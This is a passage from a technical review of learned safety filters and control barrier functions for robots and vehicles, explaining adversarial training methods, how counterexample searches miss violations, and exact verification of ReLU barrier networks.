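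The disturbance network has a higher learning rate than the controller, so that it stays close to the best response while the controller changes slowly. But it is trained against only that controller, whereas the filter has to evaluate actions from a task policy. Oh and colleagues therefore freeze the critic and train the disturbance network further on states and actions from many controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs with different random seeds. When the filter runs, it evaluates Q at the disturbance this network outputs, instead of solving for the worst w for every candidate action.

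The theorem about the largest safe set holds for the exact V. For the networks, Oh and colleagues prove only a local result. If no small change to the disturbance network's parameters would lower Q at any state and action, then an action that meets the condition against this network also meets it against every disturbance policy with nearby parameters. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and it doesn't cover disturbances of a different kind. For example, if the network has learned to push a robot from the left, the guarantee may not cover a more dangerous push from the right. The result also relies on the critic's estimate of Q, which may be wrong.

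### ISAACS, gameplay filters and MAGICS

The three-network scheme comes from ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety). Hsu and colleagues update the critic and the disturbance network several times for each controller update, and keep a leaderboard of past controllers and disturbance policies. In each episode, the controller trains against an opponent sampled from this leaderboard, with stronger opponents more likely to be chosen. This discourages the controller from adapting to a single opponent.

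The test system was the five-coordinate car, which had to stay on a straight road and avoid obstacles. This system was small enough to compare the networks with the grid solution. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, so it erred mostly on the cautious side. Against the true worst disturbance, the learned controller failed when started from 10.4% of the states that the best controller can keep safe.

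The learned disturbance policy was weaker than the true worst case. In 12% of the states from which the learned controller fails against the worst-case disturbance, a simulated game against the learned disturbance ended safely. Hsu and colleagues point out that a poor controller makes a filter based on simulated games more cautious, but a poor disturbance policy makes dangerous states look safe.

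They then compared several safety filters, using the grid solution's worst disturbance as the attacker:

| How the filter judges an action | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Sign of the learned critic | 94% |
| Simulated game between the two learned policies | 99% |
| Simulation that encloses every allowed disturbance, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

Only the last filter comes with a proof, which covers the simulated horizon. It intervened more often than the simulated game did. Requiring the critic's value to exceed 0.05 instead of 0 also gave 100%, but without a proof. The learned controller could stay safe from all 395 starting states, so the percentages leave out the states from which it fails.

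*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applies the simulated-game filter to four-legged robots with 36 state coordinates and 12 control inputs. Before each action, the filter simulates that action followed by a match between the learned safety controller and the learned adversary. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without failing, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the safety controller takes over. One simulated match per decision is fast enough for real-time use. In physical experiments on two kinds of robot, the filter was effective against tugging and against terrain that the simulation did not include. The method relies on the principle that a strategy that beats the worst opponent beats every other one. The principle applies here only if the learned adversary is the worst opponent, which was not the case on the five-coordinate car.

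A controller and an adversary that learn together can oscillate instead of improving. To make training converge, *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the adversary a faster learning rate and uses a new gradient for the critic, which accounts for how both policies will respond when the critic changes. The paper proves that training with these changes converges to a local equilibrium of the game if the networks start close to one. It doesn't prove that training from a random start will find an equilibrium, or that the adversary found there is the worst possible.

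The new gradient takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one for SAC, the algorithm underlying CRABS and ISAACS, though an approximation reduces this to 1.8 times. For A2C, an older algorithm, the factor is about 5.5. Wang and colleagues held tournaments on a pendulum, pairing each method's controller with every method's disturbance. With A2C, the MAGICS controller's win rate was 9 to 22 percentage points higher than that of a baseline with equal learning rates. With SAC, the advantage was only 0.5 to 5 points.

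They also trained a controller for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, against simulated pulls of up to 50 N. On the real robot, it withstood a person's tugging for 25 seconds, with peaks above 120 N. With a controller trained using ISAACS, the robot fell at a lower peak force, but the pulls were made by hand and so were not identical. A more recent paper, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), applies MAGICS to games between robots. It trains safety filters for a task with 62 observed quantities and 12 action dimensions.

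### The disturbed pendulum

Oh and colleagues first tested their barrier on a pendulum that a motor must keep within 60 degrees of upright while a bounded force pushes it. Because the pendulum has only two state coordinates, they could compute the largest safe set on a grid, and the learned set nearly matched it. They also compared their barrier with two hand-made ones. They derived the first, a valid barrier, from an emergency manoeuvre. The second was a formula from an earlier study that had set no limit on the motor, and they note that it is not valid when the motor is limited.

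When the pendulum is upright, the borrowed formula certifies speeds up to 0.5 radians per second and the derived barrier certifies speeds up to about 0.98. The true limit, according to the equations of motion, is about 3.0.

To test safety, they computed the worst disturbance separately for each of the three filters and simulated 20 runs from near the edge of each certified set. Every run was safe, including those with the invalid formula, so the test couldn't distinguish a valid barrier from an invalid one. This is probably because the formula certifies only angles within about 17 degrees of upright, and a pendulum that leaves this set can still be far from the 60 degrees at which it fails.

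### The simulated quadruped

The larger test used a simulated Go2 with 36 state coordinates. A simple task policy steered it forward while the disturbance network applied a force of up to 50 N in any direction at any point on the torso. A trial failed if a monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground.

| Filter | Safe trials out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Learned action-value barrier | 50 (100%) |
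| Switching filter | 19 (38%) |
| None | 8 (16%) |

The switching filter kept alternating between the task policy and the safety controller, so the robot made little progress. Oh and colleagues attribute the filter's low score to errors in the learned value, which late intervention makes worse. The action-value barrier changed the task policy's actions by smaller amounts, and the robot walked forward steadily.

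The gap between the filters is far too large to be chance, but the perfect score is limited evidence of safety because the network that pushed the robot was the same one the action-value filter used to predict pushes. Its predictions were therefore exactly right, and a push that this network had not learned to make could have a lower Q than the predicted one. The switching filter used a safety controller from the earlier stage of training, before Oh and colleagues retrained the disturbance network. Part of the gap may therefore come from how well each filter's training matched the test, as well as from gradual intervention. Even against this network, 50 safe trials are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

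A harder task produced more failures. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had the simulated Go2 jump across a 25 cm gap under pushes of up to 30 N in *Winning a Won Game*. They extended the method so that the barrier preserves the robot's ability to finish a task as well as to avoid failure. One value function covers reaching a target region, and another covers staying in it safely. They compared this filter with the original barrier, which only avoids failure, and with one that only requires the robot to reach the far side safely, running 1,000 episodes with each.

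| Barrier | Safe | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the target | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach the target and stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The original type of barrier had a perfect score in the walking test but was unsafe in about one in seven episodes of the jumping task, even though the pushes were weaker. Landing after a jump is presumably harder than walking, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The extended barrier was about as safe as the original and nearly always got the robot across. It also worked in a jump on the real robot. *Winning a Won Game* states that the guarantees for exact values do not automatically extend to learned ones.

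### Learning unsafe behaviour first

*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) uses a trajectory adversary without a game. AdvEx-RL, the paper's method, first trains an adversary that controls the system itself and maximizes the expected cost of safety violations. It then freezes the adversary and trains a safety policy to behave as differently from it as possible, while also moving to states where the adversary is expected to do less damage. The adversary's critic later serves as a filter that switches control to the safety policy when an action's predicted cost exceeds a threshold.

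This critic predicts the cost if the adversary takes control, whereas a barrier function depends on whether the best possible control can still prevent a failure. Suppose a car is heading toward a wall and the adversary can only brake or coast. It will coast, so the predicted cost depends only on how soon the car hits the wall. A car moving at 10 m/s with 25 m of road left and a car moving at 1 m/s with 2.5 m left would both crash in 2.5 seconds, so they get the same score. But the fast car needs all 25 m to stop, while the slow one needs only 0.25 m. Any threshold that protects the fast car also makes the slow car brake far earlier than it needs to.

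The theory behind AdvEx-RL assumes that the adversary is optimal and that every state has at least one action leading to a safe state. The second assumption fails for a car travelling at 10 m/s half a metre from the wall, because no action leads to a safe state. The theorem guarantees only a lower probability of violations, so they can still occur.

Rahman and colleagues compared AdvEx-RL with seven other methods on three navigation tasks with walls and obstacles. AdvEx-RL was the safest when they perturbed the agent's actions or changed the dynamics, with a minimum safety score above 75%. The score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation. A score of 75% could mean that a quarter of episodes fail immediately or that every episode fails three quarters of the way through, so it isn't comparable to the share of safe trials in the quadruped tests.

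### When a trajectory adversary is worth its cost

A learned disturbance policy is useful only if disturbances matter and the worst one is hard to compute. For the car, the worst slope is always the steepest. For the pendulum, the force enters the equations of motion linearly, so in continuous time the worst choice is one of its two extremes, and a filter could check both. The worst push on a walking robot is harder to find, because the push can vary in direction, strength and point of contact, and its effect depends on which feet are on the ground. For the robot, a network that proposes a push in one pass needs much less computation than a fresh optimization for every candidate action.

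Training also requires a setting where failures are acceptable. The adversary in CRABS only searched a learned model, but ISAACS and its successors learn from runs in which the adversary tries to make the system fail. Wang and colleagues trained their quadruped controller for 1.5 million steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot. Without a good simulator, it is safer to begin with a state search that uses a cautious learned model.

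A state search is also simpler when the dynamics are known and the system has few dimensions, because it needs no second policy. This advantage shrinks in higher dimensions, where the certified set is harder to sample.

Training can combine the two kinds of adversary. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2024) train a controller with a Lyapunov function, which proves stability rather than safety. They fix the disturbance policy while a search finds states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and adds them to the training set. Then they fix the controller and train the disturbance policy to destabilize the system. If the dynamics are unknown, the disturbance is an error, within a chosen limit, added to a learned model's prediction. The same method could train a barrier function, with the disturbance policy supplying the hardest conditions and the search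 checking states that trajectories under that policy never reach.

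## How violations are missed

Adversarial training ends when the adversary stops returning counterexamples. This can happen because no violations remain or because the adversary cannot find the ones that do, and the loss is zero in both cases. A better search would find some of the missed violations, but even a search that always finds the true maximum will miss those hidden by errors in the dynamics model or the list of unsafe states.

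### A search region that is too small

Every search covers a bounded region, which the designer usually chooses before training. Suppose the braking car again has h = d − cv and c = 0.5, but the adversary searches only speeds up to 1.5 m/s instead of 5. On the edge of the certified set the loss is 0.1v − 0.01 − 0.2c, so the worst state in the region has v = 1.5 and a loss of 0.04. One update raises c to 0.7, the loss falls to zero, and training stops.

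The resulting barrier, h = d − 0.7v, is 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 for a car moving at 4 m/s and 3 m from the wall, so it certifies the car as safe. But the car needs 4 m to stop and will hit the wall at 2 m/s. The training record doesn't show this failure because the search, though exact within its region, did not include 4 m/s. A search that included that speed would have found the violation, since h falls to −0.05 after one step.

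The barrier is correct for slow cars. A braking car never speeds up, so one that starts below 1.5 m/s stays in the searched region. Between 1.5 and 2.8 m/s, some certified states break the invariance condition, but the car can still stop in time from all of them. Above 2.8 m/s, where v²/4 exceeds 0.7v, the barrier certifies cars that will crash.

Other violations are harmless, as in the earlier training run. With c = 1.45, for example, a car at 5 m/s and 7.25 m breaks the invariance condition but stops in 6.25 m. A tester who looks only for crashes would miss this violation. Checking the invariance condition would catch it but would not distinguish it from the dangerous violation at 4 m/s. The tester can tell them apart by simulating the system from each violation onwards.

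In operation, the sign of this cause is that the system leaves the searched region, and logging such exits takes almost no extra work. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) train one barrier for a drone and reuse it for every obstacle on a map. They trained it on sampled states without an adversary, but the same limit applies, and their theorem guarantees safety only until the state leaves the checked region. In 1,152 simulated quadrotor flights, the state left that region once, for seven time steps, when the quadrotor tilted to 29.6 degrees and the checks had covered tilts only up to 28.6 degrees.

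### Narrow violations in many dimensions

Suppose that a violation spans 1% of the range of every coordinate. In two dimensions it fills one ten-thousandth of the region, and the probability that 10,000 independent uniform samples all miss it is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

Random sampling can miss a small region where the barrier function violates its conditions. If that region is one hundredth as wide as the sampled region in each dimension, a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 30,000 uniform samples in two dimensions and 300 million in four. In four dimensions it fills one hundred-millionth of the sampled region, and 10,000 samples miss it with probability 99.99%.

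If none of 10,000 samples is a violation, then with 95% confidence violations fill less than 0.03% of the region. A box of that size spans 1.7% of each coordinate's range in two dimensions but 44% in ten, so in ten dimensions this seemingly strict test could miss a violation almost half as wide as the region in every coordinate.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, work out how dense the samples must be to rule violations out. Let L_h and L_f bound the slopes of h and of the closed-loop dynamics, and suppose that a sample s passes with a margin δ, so that h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s) + δ. For plain invariance, their bound then covers every state within a distance of

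(δ + (1 − α)h(s)) / (L_h L_f).

The allowed distance between samples grows with h, so samples can be further apart deep inside the certified set. With the constants from Mulagaleti and Del Prete's two-dimensional example, the distance is about 0.004 where h = 0 and 0.17 where h = 0.5. Checking the whole set at one density took 2.1 to 2.8 million samples in that example, and varying the density reduced this to between 110,000 and 270,000. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The bound also requires a value of L_f that is not too low, but the simple estimate they suggest, the steepest slope between sampled pairs of states, can underestimate L_f and never overestimates it.

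Random sampling can also miss violations that occupy zero volume in the state space. Bhave and Khound trained one quadrotor barrier on nine numbers computed from the 12 state coordinates, including the overall speed of rotation. Near the edge of the certified set, the barrier condition held at 99.97% of sampled states, but when they set the rotation to zero, as in hover, it held at only 69.6%. While the quadrotor rotates, its motors can raise h by slowing the rotation, but in hover there is no rotation to slow. Random samples practically never have a rotation of exactly zero, although a drone often flies close to it. A second barrier, trained on coordinates measured from the drone's own frame, scored 99.1% in hover and 99.98% on ordinary samples, where the two barriers were almost indistinguishable.

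Bhave and Khound found the weakness because they knew from their theory where to look. They used the same approach with a simulated aircraft that moves in a vertical plane. When the aircraft approaches an obstacle from above, it can brake with its engine, but from below it can only cut the thrust and let gravity slow it down. A barrier that did not take the obstacle's direction as an input led to collisions in 3 of 288 runs from rest, and one that did led to none, a difference that could be due to chance. They then started the aircraft below the obstacle, already moving at speed. Without direction as an input, it collided from 16 of the 65 starts where braking could have prevented a collision, compared with 5 for the barrier that took direction as an input.

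In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a verifier found 14,917 regions in which a trained driving network broke its safety specification. The paper attributes these violations to worst cases that rarely occur during training, which ordinary reinforcement learning typically fails to learn.

Designers can compensate for a violation by requiring a higher value of h. According to *ConDR* (2026), existing methods that do this for learned safety values shift the boundary by the size of the worst violation. A single severe violation therefore shrinks the certified set everywhere, even if it occurs only in a narrow region. If the search misses that violation, the correction is too small.

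### Local maxima and flat gradients

A gradient search can find a violation from anywhere in its basin of attraction, the set of states from which uphill steps lead to it. Suppose the four-dimensional violation above, 1% wide, has a basin that spans 30% of each range. The basin fills 0.81% of the region, so about 81 of 10,000 random starts lead to the violation, which blind sampling would almost certainly miss. In ten dimensions, a basin of the same width fills only 0.0006% of the region, and there is a 94% chance that all 10,000 starts miss it.

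Gradients don't help find a violation if its basin is no wider than the violation itself. The car's loss rises steadily with speed, so its basin is the whole region, but a neural barrier can have a thin spike surrounded by states where the gradient points away from it. Hover is an extreme case in the nine-number barrier, because the motors' help vanishes abruptly at zero rotation instead of fading as the rotation slows, so no gradient points towards the violation.

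The adversary's search can also miss violations because the gradient is zero or close to it. If the adversary maximizes the hinge max(0, −h(s′)) instead of −h(s′), the gradient is zero wherever h(s′) > 0, so a candidate that starts at such a state never moves. A barrier network with a saturating output function such as tanh causes a similar problem, because h barely changes near its upper and lower limits. In both cases the search returns roughly the states it started from, and more steps do not raise the loss.

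Researchers who trained image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs encountered this problem in the 2010s and called it gradient masking. Some classifiers seemed robust only because their gradients had become useless to the attack used in training. Attacks that did not depend on those gradients still made them misclassify images.

Even with informative gradients, a candidate may climb to a local maximum and stop there. If every maximum the candidates reach is below zero, the search finds no violation, even if a higher one elsewhere is positive. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* that training then calls a formal verifier too early because the search found nothing. The verifier finds the violation that the search missed, training resumes, and the cycle may repeat many times.

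One study compared a gradient search with a search for whole regions of violations. The region search draws random states, labels each one as a violation or not, and trains a group of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the search samples counterexamples from the boxes they classify as violating. Both methods trained a barrier for a fixed controller on five systems, with three runs each, and both used an exact verifier for the final proof. In the table, the certified share is the fraction of states that lie in the certified set, out of those from which the controller stayed safe for 100 simulated steps.

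| System | State coordinates | Verifier calls, gradient search | Verifier calls, region search | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Model race car | 4 | timed out | 6.3 | – | 61.6% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 49.0% | 69.9% |

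The verifier is called again only if the previous call ended without a proof, because it either found a counterexample or reached no verdict. On the robot arm, this happened an average of about eight times per run with the gradient search, but the number varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 calls.

The region search took between a fifth and a half as long as the gradient search on the four systems where both finished. But it also needed six or seven verifier calls on the race car and the arm, so it too missed violations that remained. It can only mark a region if some of its random samples land there, so it is subject to the sampling problem above. Its boxes also fit curved boundaries poorly, which Clement and colleagues say is why the certified set on the cart-pole was slightly smaller.

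Replacing the region search with uniform sampling increased training on the pendulum from about 1,600 rounds to about 1,900. On the six-dimensional arm, uniform sampling produced no verified barrier within 5,000 rounds, while the region search produced one in about 2,100.

### Repairs that open new violations

Training may fail to remove violations even when the search finds them, because an update that repairs h at one state changes it at others. In the car example, lowering k to satisfy one sample made the barrier certify new states where the violation was slightly worse. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with their quadcopter, where training on one counterexample at a time never finished. When this happens, the loss on the current counterexamples typically falls after every update, but each new search finds violations about as severe as the last ones.

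In *Adaptive Constraint Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Methods in Constrained Optimization*, Müller, Dimitrieski and colleagues (2026) measured how large a violation remains after very long training. They learned a control barrier function for the Dubins car, a simple model of a steered vehicle. Each barrier condition at each data point was a separate constraint, and each update used one constraint or a batch of eight. One method drew constraints uniformly. The other kept a list of recently violated constraints and drew half its samples from that list and half from the full set. A constraint left the list after passing enough tests in a row.

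Keeping a list of old violations made the worst violation after 10 million updates roughly 3 to 10 times smaller, over four versions of the problem and 100 runs of each, but some violation remained. This is a favourable case for training. The barrier is a weighted sum of about 3,400 fixed functions and the constraints are linear in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a local optimum, as it might with a neural network. The remaining violations may be harmless, since every constraint included a safety margin and a small shortfall can leave the barrier condition itself satisfied. However, the measurement covers only the data points, not the states between them.

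Other methods alternate between training and verification until they succeed or run out of time. Shakhesi and colleagues set a time limit and count a run as failed if it has not produced a verified barrier by then. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* reports that FOSSIL, a tool based on counterexamples, often needs many cycles, each with up to 1,000 training passes. For random systems, Cao and colleagues say that retraining on counterexamples cannot guarantee a certificate valid everywhere.

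A loop can also converge while violations remain. Qin and colleagues consider theirs converged when new counterexamples no longer reduce the share of violations. For the car with tyre slip, the first barrier failed on more than half of its boundary, and retraining still left 13.6% uncertified. Qin and colleagues note that such a loop may never finish unless the policy is already nearly safe and the network can represent the certified set. Simulating the policy from the remaining violations tests the first condition, because a crash means the policy needs to change. Retraining with a larger network tests the second.

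### An adversary fitted to one controller

When the adversary tests a barrier certificate, it computes each next state with one policy, so its results apply only to that policy. Suppose the adversary has found no violation of h = d − v²/4 for a car that always brakes at 2 m/s², and a later policy brakes at only 1.5 m/s². At 10 m/s and 30 m from the wall, h is 5, so the barrier certifies the car as safe. The new policy needs 33.3 m to stop and hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. An adversary that still assumes braking at 2 m/s² will not find this violation.

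Qin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They learned a barrier for a neural driving policy, then started two standard controllers, the Stanley steering rule and one that plans ahead with a model, inside the barrier's certified set. In the trajectories they plotted, both controllers left the set, while the neural policy stayed inside. This confirms that the set is certified only for the neural policy. However, a controller can leave the set without having an accident, and the experiment did not measure which violations an adversary would have missed.

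Learned disturbance policies also specialize in the faults of the controller they train against. Once training has corrected those faults, a robot may withstand its old adversary but not a different kind of push. The quadruped's perfect score in the previous section does not rule this out, because the test reused the filter's own adversary. A better test freezes the final controller and trains several new disturbance policies against it from different random starts. If one of them makes the robot fail far more often than the old adversary did, the old adversary was too specialized.

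### Errors that the model shares with the adversary

Luo and Ma's adversary searches for violations in a learned model. Their theory assumes that this model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted set of next states contains the true one. In practice, the set contains only one mean prediction from each of five networks, and the true next state will almost never equal any of these five points.

The check at a state is still sound if at least one of the five predicted states has an h no higher than that of the true next state. If the networks' errors were independent and equally likely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic, all five predictions would be too optimistic at about one state in 32. But the networks learn from the same data, so they tend to err in the same direction. If they always did, the check would be too optimistic at half of all states. An overly optimistic check hides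 a violation only when the error is larger than the margin by which the predictions pass.

Suppose the five networks predict that the car brakes at between 1.9 and 2 m/s², but the brakes have worn since the data were collected and now deliver only 1.7 m/s². A barrier that is exact for the weakest prediction certifies the car as safe at 10 m/s with 26.3 m to stop, but the real car needs 29.4 m. The adversary cannot find the unsafe states between these distances however long it searches, because it uses the same five networks to compute every next state. Measuring how much the networks disagree doesn't reveal the error either, because they nearly agree.

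Luo and Ma acknowledge this limit and describe learning a model with provable calibration as an open problem, especially when it must predict for states unlike those in its training data. In a footnote, they explain that they do not claim formal guarantees because the min-max problem is nonconvex and because worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

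A margin can compensate for model error if the size of the error is known. If the predicted next state is at most e away from the true one and h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the true next state is certified whenever the predicted one has h ≥ Le. Kaypak and colleagues, who also check their barrier on a group of learned models, similarly use the model error to relate the condition on the models to the condition on the real system. The adversary cannot supply e, which has to be estimated from real transitions that the model did not see in training, ideally near the edge of the certified set, where errors do the most harm.

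A monitor can also test the barrier condition on the real system while it runs. The one that Cao and colleagues designed for random systems keeps a score that starts at 1. At every step it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(h(s) − h(s′)),

where λ controls the sensitivity and is small enough to keep the factor from becoming negative. If h does not fall on average, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 during a run, so a score of 20 is strong evidence that the condition fails. With λ = 5 and an h that falls by 0.02 at every step, the alarm comes after 32 steps. The monitor can only judge states that the system visits. Its alarm also doesn't predict an accident, since h may be falling in a harmless part of the state space.

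### Control applied only at intervals

In continuous time, a safety filter can wait until the system reaches the boundary h = 0 and then act immediately. A digital controller chooses an action and holds it for a fixed interval before measuring the state again. Suppose the car's filter checks h = d − v²/4 every 0.1 s and brakes only when h has reached zero. At 10 m/s and h = 0.5, it lets the car coast. One interval later, the car has travelled 1 m and h is −0.5. Full braking from then on keeps h at −0.5, so the car hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

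The barrier in this example is valid in continuous time because full braking keeps h constant everywhere on the boundary, so a search of the continuous-time condition would find no violation. That is the wrong condition to check because it assumes the controller reacts instantly. Halving the control interval halves the largest possible overshoot at this speed, from 1 m to 0.5 m, but does not eliminate it.

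Bhave and Khound observed this in their quadrotor tests, where the controller held each action for 0.05 s. The continuous-time condition held at every state the quadrotor visited near the edge of the certified set. In every set of tests, however, h still became negative, and between one and seven runs entered the 40 cm safety margin around an obstacle, by up to 25 cm. None of these runs hit the obstacle itself, because the controller also simulated each action before using it and braked if h would become negative. With the barrier alone, 5 of 576 runs ended in a collision.

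To expose this cause, the adversary should evaluate h after holding the action constant for a full interval, as in Luo and Ma's discrete-time condition. This check can still miss violations between steps. At 10 m/s the car covers a metre per step, so it could pass through a post 20 cm thick without any recorded state being unsafe. Simulating the motion between steps reveals such cases.

### An unsafe set that omits a real danger

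The designer supplies the set of unsafe states, and the barrier conditions refer only to that set. Suppose the car measures its distance d to the wall from a sensor half a metre behind the front bumper. The designer marks d < 0 as unsafe, but the bumper touches the wall at d = 0.5. The barrier h = d − v²/4 meets every condition and certifies a car that would stop at d = 0.2, although its bumper hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. No adversary can return this state as a counterexample because it violates none of the conditions.

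Assumptions about the surroundings can also leave out dangers. Bhave and Khound treat obstacles as stationary spheres. Clement and colleagues verified a model of their race car in which the free space on either side of the car stays constant, so the proof doesn't cover another car moving into that space.

An accident at a state with h ≥ 0 is the clearest sign that the designer's list of hazards is incomplete, provided that the recorded run satisfies the invariance condition throughout. Testers can find such gaps earlier by using a measure of harm that does not come from the list, such as contact forces in a detailed simulator, or by having people who did not write the list review possible hazards.

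### Testing with an independent adversary

An evaluation that reuses the training adversary is likely to miss the same violations that training missed. A stronger evaluation searches a wider region with more candidates and more steps, and it starts from new states rather than candidates left over from training. Liu and colleagues found their worst violation with a larger search than the one they used in training. Adding a gradient-free method helps find violations in flat regions, where gradient-based search can stall. Computing the next states with a separate model or the real system helps find violations hidden by errors in the training model.

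Testers can also check the adversary by planting a violation. For the car, they could set c back to 0.7 and see whether the search returns a state such as 4 m/s and 3 m. If the search misses a known violation, its failure to find any in the trained barrier is only weak evidence that none exist.

The choice of starting states matters as much as the strength of the search. Bhave and Khound tested a hand-designed barrier on their simulated aircraft at two of its more permissive settings. When the aircraft started from rest, 1 of 288 runs ended in a collision at the first setting and 3 of 288 at the second. When it started at speed towards an obstacle, 26 of the 138 starts that the barrier certified ended in a collision at the first setting and 84 of 235 at the second.

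| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is zero, but the system visits states outside the searched region | Search region too small | Search beyond every state that operation can reach, and log exits |
| Almost all samples pass, but failures cluster in special situations such as hover | Narrow violation | Sample densely where the physics suggests a weakness, and calculate how large a violation the samples could miss |
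| Candidates barely move, or restarts end at very different losses | Flat gradients or local maxima | Climb −h(s′) instead of the hinge, restart from new states, and add a search without gradients |
| The loss on current counterexamples falls, but new searches keep finding violations | Repairs open new violations | Recheck all old counterexamples after each update, then try larger batches or a larger network |
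| The barrier or filter passes with the training controller but fails with another | Adversary fitted to one controller | Freeze the final controller and train new adversaries against it |
| The model shows no violations, but h falls further on the real system than predicted | Model error shared with the adversary | Compare predicted and real values of h on new data, and monitor h in operation |
| The continuous-time condition holds, but h becomes negative between control updates | Control applied at intervals | Evaluate h after a full interval with the action held, and simulate the motion in between |
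| An accident happens although h ≥ 0 and the invariance condition holds | Unsafe set omits a danger | Review the hazards independently, and measure harm directly |
| The training adversary finds nothing | No violations remain, or the adversary is too weak | Run a stronger, independent adversary, and check that it finds planted violations |

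## Checking a trained barrier

A stronger adversary can find violations that training missed, but it cannot prove that none remain, because a proof has to cover every state in a region. Some methods try to prove or disprove a barrier after training, and others build the proof into training. Random sampling establishes less than a proof because it only bounds how common violations can be. A runtime monitor establishes the least before deployment, since it collects evidence of violations while the system operates.

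### Exact checks of ReLU networks

Many neural barriers consist of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs. A neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output x. As long as no neuron switches, h is a linear function of the state. So the network divides the state space into flat-sided pieces, called linear regions, and the gradient of h is constant within each one.

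*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these regions to decide whether a certificate is valid in continuous time. The paper proves that invariance holds if and only if, in every region that contains a piece of the boundary h = 0, the region's gradient gives ḣ ≥ 0 along that piece. At a corner where several regions meet, h has no single gradient, but it is enough to test each region separately with its edges included. An earlier exact method (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also tests every combination of regions that meet, which makes 1,023 combinations for ten regions at one corner.

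For example, take the braking car in continuous time, with speeds up to 5 m/s and the barrier

h = d − v − max(0, v − 2).

Its single ReLU neuron switches on at 2 m/s. Below that speed, h = d − v and ḣ = 2 − v, which is never negative. Above it, h = d − 2v + 2 and ḣ = 4 − v, which is negative above 4 m/s. The barrier therefore fails the check, for instance at v = 5 and d = 8. Subtracting 0.5·max(0, v − 4) from h repairs it, because ḣ becomes 5 − v above 4 m/s and so is not negative at speeds up to 5 m/s. The repaired barrier requires 8.5 m of road at 5 m/s, compared with 12.5 m for the best barrier of the form d − cv. More neurons would follow the stopping distance more closely but create more regions to check.

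For a larger network, the check has three steps:

1. Pick one initial state and one unsafe state, so that h has opposite signs at the two. Halve the line between them repeatedly until its ends almost meet at the boundary, and identify the region there.
2. Find the faces of that region that the boundary crosses, and add the regions on the other side to a list. Repeat for every region on the list until no new ones appear.
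3. In each listed region, minimize ḣ over the piece of boundary inside it.

A single negative value in step 3 disproves the certificate. If the dynamics are linear, the minimization is a linear program and its result is exact, so it can also prove the condition. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the optimizer may miss the true minimum, so Ren and colleagues then use dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, which either proves that no violating state exists or reports that one may exist within a small numerical tolerance. The second result would be inconclusive, but it never occurred in their experiments.

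The initial and unsafe conditions are easier to check. If the set of initial states is connected and does not touch the boundary, one correctly classified point shows that the whole set is on the right side. The same holds for the unsafe set.

The list in step 2 is guaranteed to be complete only if the boundary is a single connected piece. If the certified set has a hole, its boundary has at least two pieces, and the method follows only the one it started on.

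### Twenty-four certificates

Ren and colleagues checked 24 networks on four systems. They proved 17 valid and the other seven invalid, because invariance failed in all seven.

| System | State coordinates | Proved | Disproved | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 to 774 s |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 to 19,686 s |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 to 22,571 s |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 348 to 31,113 s |

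The 2023 method produced a conclusive result on only five of the 24, all on Arch3. On the others it returned no answer or ran out of memory. It also cannot disprove a certificate, so one that fails the test may still be valid.

All seven disproofs concern the networks and do not show that any of the systems is unsafe. In Decay, for instance, every coordinate shrinks steadily towards zero. The system starts within 0.2 of the origin, and the nearest unsafe state is more than 6 units away, so the simple function h = 1 − |s|² is a valid certificate. Two of the four networks trained for this system still failed.

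Six of the 13 networks with two hidden layers failed, compared with one of the 11 with one hidden layer. These rates may not carry over to adversarial training, because Ren and colleagues trained every network with Zhao and colleagues' 2020 method. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method does not feed counterexamples back into training.

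The checking time grows quickly with the size of the network. On Decay, a network with two layers of eight neurons had 687 regions on its boundary and took 348 seconds to check. A network with ten neurons per layer had 3,052 regions and took 1,953 seconds, and one with twelve had 7,728 regions and took 31,113 seconds (about 8.6 hours). Adding four neurons per layer made the check almost 90 times as long, and even the largest of these networks is tiny by machine learning standards.

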